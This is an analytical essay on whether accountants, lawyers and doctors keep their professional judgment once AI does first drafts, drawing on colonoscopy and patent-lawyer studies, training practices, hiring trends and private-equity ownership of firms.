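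A signer can use her power to refuse only if she knows when to refuse. She needs enough time to examine the return, a record of the software's recent mistakes, and some assurance that holding back a return won't reduce her pay. An owner can provide all of these without a change in the law. If the owner doesn't, making her liable will mostly determine who is punished after an error.

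## Does professional judgment survive when AI does the first draft?

Experienced professionals will probably keep most of their judgment for some years after AI takes over the first draft. It is much less certain that people who start their careers with AI will develop the same judgment. The best experiment on lawyers tested too few juniors to answer the question, and nobody appears to have published a study of skills in an AI-enabled roll-up.

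Professional judgment can mean noticing that a plausible number is wrong for a particular client. Suppose a plumber's draft tax return claims $3,000 for fuel. The receipts are in the file and the total is right, but his accountant remembers that he sold his van in March and asks who used the fuel. Judgment can also mean refusing to sign. Huang and colleagues distinguish between extracting the date and amount of a company's loan agreement, which anyone can check, and deciding whether a manager's email is credible evidence that the company will soon refinance. An auditor who doubts the email may have to withhold an opinion that the client badly wants.

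Experts could lose their professional judgment through lack of practice, and juniors might never develop it. Professionals could also keep their judgment but lose the authority to act on it, and more training would not help with that.

### Skill loss among experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen and was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

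Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, that rate was 22.4 percent across 648 examinations. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which is also below the original rate, though chance could explain that difference.

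The centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The researchers couldn't check whether doctors were hurrying because they had no data on how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. A roll-up that introduced AI and took on more clients in the same season would have the same trouble working out why its accountants were missing more.

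A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the software, but once it was removed they did no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

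The Norwegian result is only weakly reassuring, because the margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five percentage points. The two studies also tested different situations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. An accounting firm is more like the Polish centres, because it would keep using its software and ask its accountants to work unaided only on the returns that the software handles badly, which are often the hardest.

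An accounting company removed an automated system and discovered that its accountants had lost skills in the process it handled. They had relied on the software for about a decade, according to Scientific American. Esko Penttinen, a researcher at Aalto University, learned of the case by chance. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, and one company can't show how common the problem is, but the case shows that a firm may not notice the loss of skills until the software is gone.

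Opinion surveys add little, because auditors who feel threatened by AI may fear a loss of skill that has not happened. In a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, 88 percent of auditors said AI tools risk undermining professional judgment, according to Yamoah (2026). Yamoah's own research suggests that experienced auditors may resist AI partly because it threatens their professional identity.

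### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

A field experiment by economist David Autor and researchers at Google comes closest to testing whether AI weakens a professional's ability to review. The researchers randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without an AI drafting tool for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. After 90 days, drafts written with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher, which would put an average lawyer using AI ahead of about 65 percent of those working without it.

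At the end, everyone also corrected sample patent drafts without AI, a task that resembles a reviewer's work in an acquired firm. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Interviewed for *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warned young professionals about the "illusion of competence".

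The result for seniors is good evidence against a rapid loss of skill, at least in this kind of work. The tool alone may not explain it, because the lawyers who got the tool were also trained to use it, according to the trial's registration (Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). The evidence on juniors is much weaker. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, and seven of those had worked without AI. The margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study. Google paid for it and supplied the tool, and the firms draft patents for Google.

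Auditing has no equivalent evidence yet. Holmstrom and Peters's *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes two experiments on whether automation makes auditors less motivated and their later judgments worse, but it reports no results.

### What juniors learn from being corrected

Suppose a junior accountant prepares a landlord's return and deducts the whole $20,000 cost of a new roof as a repair. Her supervisor sends it back. Patching a roof is usually a repair, but replacing one is normally an improvement, which an American landlord has to deduct over 27.5 years, or about $730 a year. Because the junior committed to an answer and learned why it was wrong, she will probably check the next large repair bill more carefully. If software had classified the roof correctly, she might have approved the entry without learning the distinction, and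 she would then be badly prepared to catch a later mistake by the software.

In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline (2026) similarly argues that junior lawyers build expertise by drafting, researching and being corrected, and that AI can interrupt all three. Cline offers no data, but experiments on other learners support part of the argument. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different versions of GPT-4 for practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but 17 percent worse than the comparison group on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no significant harm. In a smaller experiment, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67 percent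 for the others.

The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites both experiments and recommends that people who are still learning make their own attempt before seeing the AI's. A tax group could follow this by having each junior prepare one return in ten by hand. That would be expensive, because a complicated return takes eight hours of data entry, but the junior could skip the typing and only decide how to treat the items that need thought, such as the roof.

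### The case for dropping routine work

Much of what juniors do may teach them little. Someone who has typed in 200 wage statements probably learns nothing from the next 200. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, points out that junior associates often wait days for corrections to their drafts, and suggests they could use AI to get criticism and revise before a partner sees the work. Faster feedback should help them learn, as long as the AI's criticism is sound.

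Some experiments have also found that people learn from working with AI. *Coach not crutch* found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better without it, perhaps because the AI gave them good examples to copy. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to summarize legal materials then did better than the others when everyone analysed a client's problem without it. Those who used AI may have had better notes on that problem, so the trial doesn't show that they would do better on a new one. When everyone later used AI to revise their memos, some of the strongest memos got worse.

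The other part of the reply is that firms can spend the saved hours on clients. The senior accountant in Thrive's pilot used some of hers to call all her clients. A junior who listened to those calls could learn how an experienced accountant finds out that a client has sold a van or taken a second job, which is hard to learn from a file.

An owner could show how staff use the time AI saves by publishing time records for each grade before and after its introduction. Suppose a junior used to spend 25 hours a week preparing returns and now spends 10. She may well learn faster than before if she spends the other 15 hours in client meetings and working through difficult cases with a senior colleague, but probably not if she spends them approving 45 more drafts at 20 minutes each. The owner could also count how often a junior's question leads to a change in a return, and compare juniors' unaided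 reviews of old files from one year to the next. Thrive has published none of these figures.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

Juniors can't learn from either kind of work if firms stop hiring them. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes a study of about 6,800 public companies in which each "AI specialist" a company hired was associated with about five fewer job postings that required accounting skills. The study covers older forms of AI, and it looks at companies' own finance departments, not accounting firms. Companies that hire AI specialists may be cutting accounting jobs for other reasons.

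Accounting firms have several reasons to hire fewer graduates. In 2025 Business Insider reported an internal plan at PwC to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years. PwC cited both technological change and unusually low staff turnover, which leaves fewer places to fill. Many firms also send routine work to cheaper service centres abroad, where juniors still learn from it but may never become reviewers at the local firm.

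In law, the last full figures from before AI agents became common show little sign of a decline in hiring. NALP, an association that tracks legal careers, reported that a record 93.4 percent of 2024 American law graduates had found jobs. But large firms had recruited many of them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the figure is weak evidence of how firms are hiring now. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) predicts that lower costs will bring firms more work, including for juniors.

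The unemployment rate of new American graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The institute says AI may be part of the reason. These figures cover all occupations, so they can't show what is happening in accounting or law.

Some firms may try to replace the old apprenticeship with formal training. Runyon (2026), in *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, writes that hybrid work, automation and offshoring have made it harder for juniors to pick up judgment from the colleagues around them, and recommends simulations instead. For example, a trainee could work through a past client's papers and compare her findings with those of senior accountants. An AI-enabled roll-up is unusually well placed to build such exercises, because software like Tax AI already stores thousands of drafts with accountants'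 corrections. The firm would need to protect clients' confidentiality and allow for the fact that the stored corrections don't include errors nobody caught.

### Authority after a sale

An accountant who recognizes a bad return still needs the time and standing to stop it. The main survey of people inside acquired accounting firms, *PE in accounting* from the trade publication Accounting Today, covers private equity in general, not AI-enabled roll-ups. Just under half of respondents said their firm's culture had suffered since the deal, just under a third said the deal had been good for the firm and its culture, and about a fifth had seen no major change.

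Several critics described pressure from targets. A manager at a very large firm said employees had little room to miss the target for utilization, the share of working hours billed to clients, and that the firm would dismiss people who stayed below it. With a target of 80 percent in a 40-hour week, an accountant has to bill 32 hours. If she spends two of those hours asking the plumber about his van and can't charge for them, she falls to 75 percent. Asking about the fuel could therefore count against her, even though nobody told her to ignore it. One partner said the firm now put meeting its investors' required metrics ahead of serving clients. Two directors said staff were leaving, and one added that most partners were waiting to leave with their money.

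Others were pleased. One partner praised the "much-needed financial rigor" that investors had brought, and another leader said the firm's best people were more engaged. Respondents generally felt their firms had kept at least some control over most areas of strategy and operations. A partner at a very large firm thought people now blamed private equity for targets that had always mattered there.

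More than two-thirds of partners were somewhat or very satisfied with their firm's experience, compared with 15 percent of other employees. Partners usually receive money from the sale, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they still control the work. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It also doesn't report departure rates, whether anyone had refused to sign something, or what happened if they did.

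Doctors have reported similar concerns. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 employed American physicians by the research organization NORC, nearly 60 percent said that ownership by non-physicians lowered the quality of care. Many respondents worked for hospitals or other companies that private equity did not own. The survey's sponsor, the Physicians Advocacy Institute, campaigns for independent practice.

### Why early quality figures may flatter a firm

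A firm can go years without training anyone properly before its reviews get worse, because its reviewers learned their trade before AI. An essay from Brookings, an American research institute, argues that the productivity gains from AI may depend on expertise that people built earlier and that a new generation may not acquire.

Suppose a tax group has 40 reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors. Two leave each year. A junior takes five years to become a reviewer, and juniors who have only worked from AI drafts will catch 60 percent. All the numbers are invented, including the error rates in the table.

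| Years after AI arrives | Reviewers who learned on AI drafts | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 returns, if 5% of drafts have one | Escaped errors per 1,000 returns, if 2.5% of drafts have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 40 | 80% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 of 40 | 75% | 12.5 | About 6 |
| 15 | 20 of 40 | 70% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 20 | 10 |

A private equity owner that sold after five years would see no decline and could honestly show the next buyer a clean record. An owner that never sells would eventually suffer from the decline, which gives Thrive a stronger reason to pay for training. The decline would start sooner if many senior people left soon after the deal, unless the firm could hire experienced replacements. Those replacements would be harder to find if every firm relied on hiring them instead of training its own staff.

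The last column gives the best reason for optimism. If better software cuts the share of drafts with errors from 5 to 2.5 percent, clients are no worse off after 25 years than at the start, even with much weaker reviewers. AI has been improving far faster than accountants retire. But the remaining errors may be those that depend on knowing the client, such as the one about fuel for a van he no longer owned.

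If a firm tested its juniors each year by having them review old files without AI, it would detect weakening judgment much earlier than it could from its error rate, because it would be testing future reviewers before clients depend on them.
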